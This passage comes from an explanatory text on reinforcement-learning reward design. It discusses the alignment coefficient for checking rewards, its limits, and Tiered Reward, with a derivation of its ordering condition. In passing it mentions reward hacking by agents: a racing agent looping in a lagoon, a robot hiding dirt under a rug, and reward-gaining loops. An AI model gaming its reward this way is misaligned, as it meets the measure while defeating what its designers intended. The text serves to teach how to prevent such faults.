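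Hand-written trajectories cover only what the designer thinks of. A designer who had never noticed the lagoon would have compared fast and slow races and found nothing wrong with the reward. The 2025 paper on the alignment coefficient therefore takes its trajectories from agents partly trained on several different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200, but a larger task may need more than 12 because it has more ways to go wrong.

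*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would train the preferred racing agents only when there were enough comparisons. The main experiments used 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few to help. Five trajectories can therefore reveal a serious fault, such as a loop that gains reward each time the agent repeats it, but they are a poor way to choose between two reasonable rewards.

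Calculated returns are also accurate only if the sensors work. The reward for the robot that hid dirt under a rug would have passed a ranking test in which the designer counted the dirt correctly. A small version of a task may lack the feature that an agent exploits in the full version. Solving the small version exactly also does not show how fast an agent will learn.

All of these checks also depend on the designer's own ranking or task metric. Booth and colleagues chose a task with an obvious metric and acknowledge that defining one is often hard. If the metric omits something important, such as the damage a robot does along the way, the return and the metric can both rise while the behaviour gets worse.

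### Rewards with a guaranteed ranking

Some rewards rule out certain wrong rankings by design. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, divide states into tiers from worst to best. In the simplest case there are three tiers: obstacles, ordinary states and goals. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the episode. If their rewards are o, b and g, the condition is

o < b/(1−γ) < g

The middle term is the return from staying in ordinary states forever. An agent that reaches a goal after t ordinary steps has a return of

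b + γb + … + γ^{t−1}b + γ^t g

One more step of delay changes this by

γ^t b + γ^{t+1} g − γ^t g = γ^t (1−γ) [b/(1−γ) − g]

This quantity is negative under the condition, so every delay before a goal lowers the return. It is positive when o replaces g, so every delay before an obstacle raises the return. The draft reward for the delivery robot breaks the rule, because −0.1/(1 − 0.99) is −10 and the penalty for a fall is only 5. A designer could have found this fault by doing that division.

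Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a reward is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy has at least as high a probability of having reached a goal and of having avoided the obstacles at every deadline, and a higher probability of one of them at some deadline. The proof does not require knowing how the environment works. Putting the three rewards in the right order does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for a small grid with lava, always with lava lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5 per cent led to a policy that was not Pareto-optimal. The exact share depends on the range they drew from.

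The guarantee does not determine how much risk to take. If every route to the goal carries some danger, standing still is also Pareto-optimal, because no policy that moves towards the goal avoids obstacles as reliably. A tiered reward with a severe enough obstacle penalty will produce that policy. The designer also has to know which tier each state belongs in, and the task must end when the agent reaches a goal.

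Tasks with subgoals can have more tiers. All rewards are then zero or negative, so an agent cannot build up a positive return by going in circles. Each tier's reward must be lower than the reward of the tier above it divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, each tier's penalty is therefore at least 100 times that of the tier above. One example with five tiers has rewards of 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. Neural networks usually need rewards in a small range, and scaling these to lie between −1 and 0 turns the −5 into about −0.000001, which is hard to tell from zero.

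Agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a plain step penalty in tests on a grid with flags to collect and on three grids shown as images. Part of this advantage comes from the tiers, which give the agent information about subgoals or its distance from the goal. In the image-based grid with four rooms, five tiers worked best and adding more slowed learning, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the scaling of the rewards. They had already lowered γ to 0.5 in that comparison to keep the rewards closer together, and this value gives an effective horizon of two steps.
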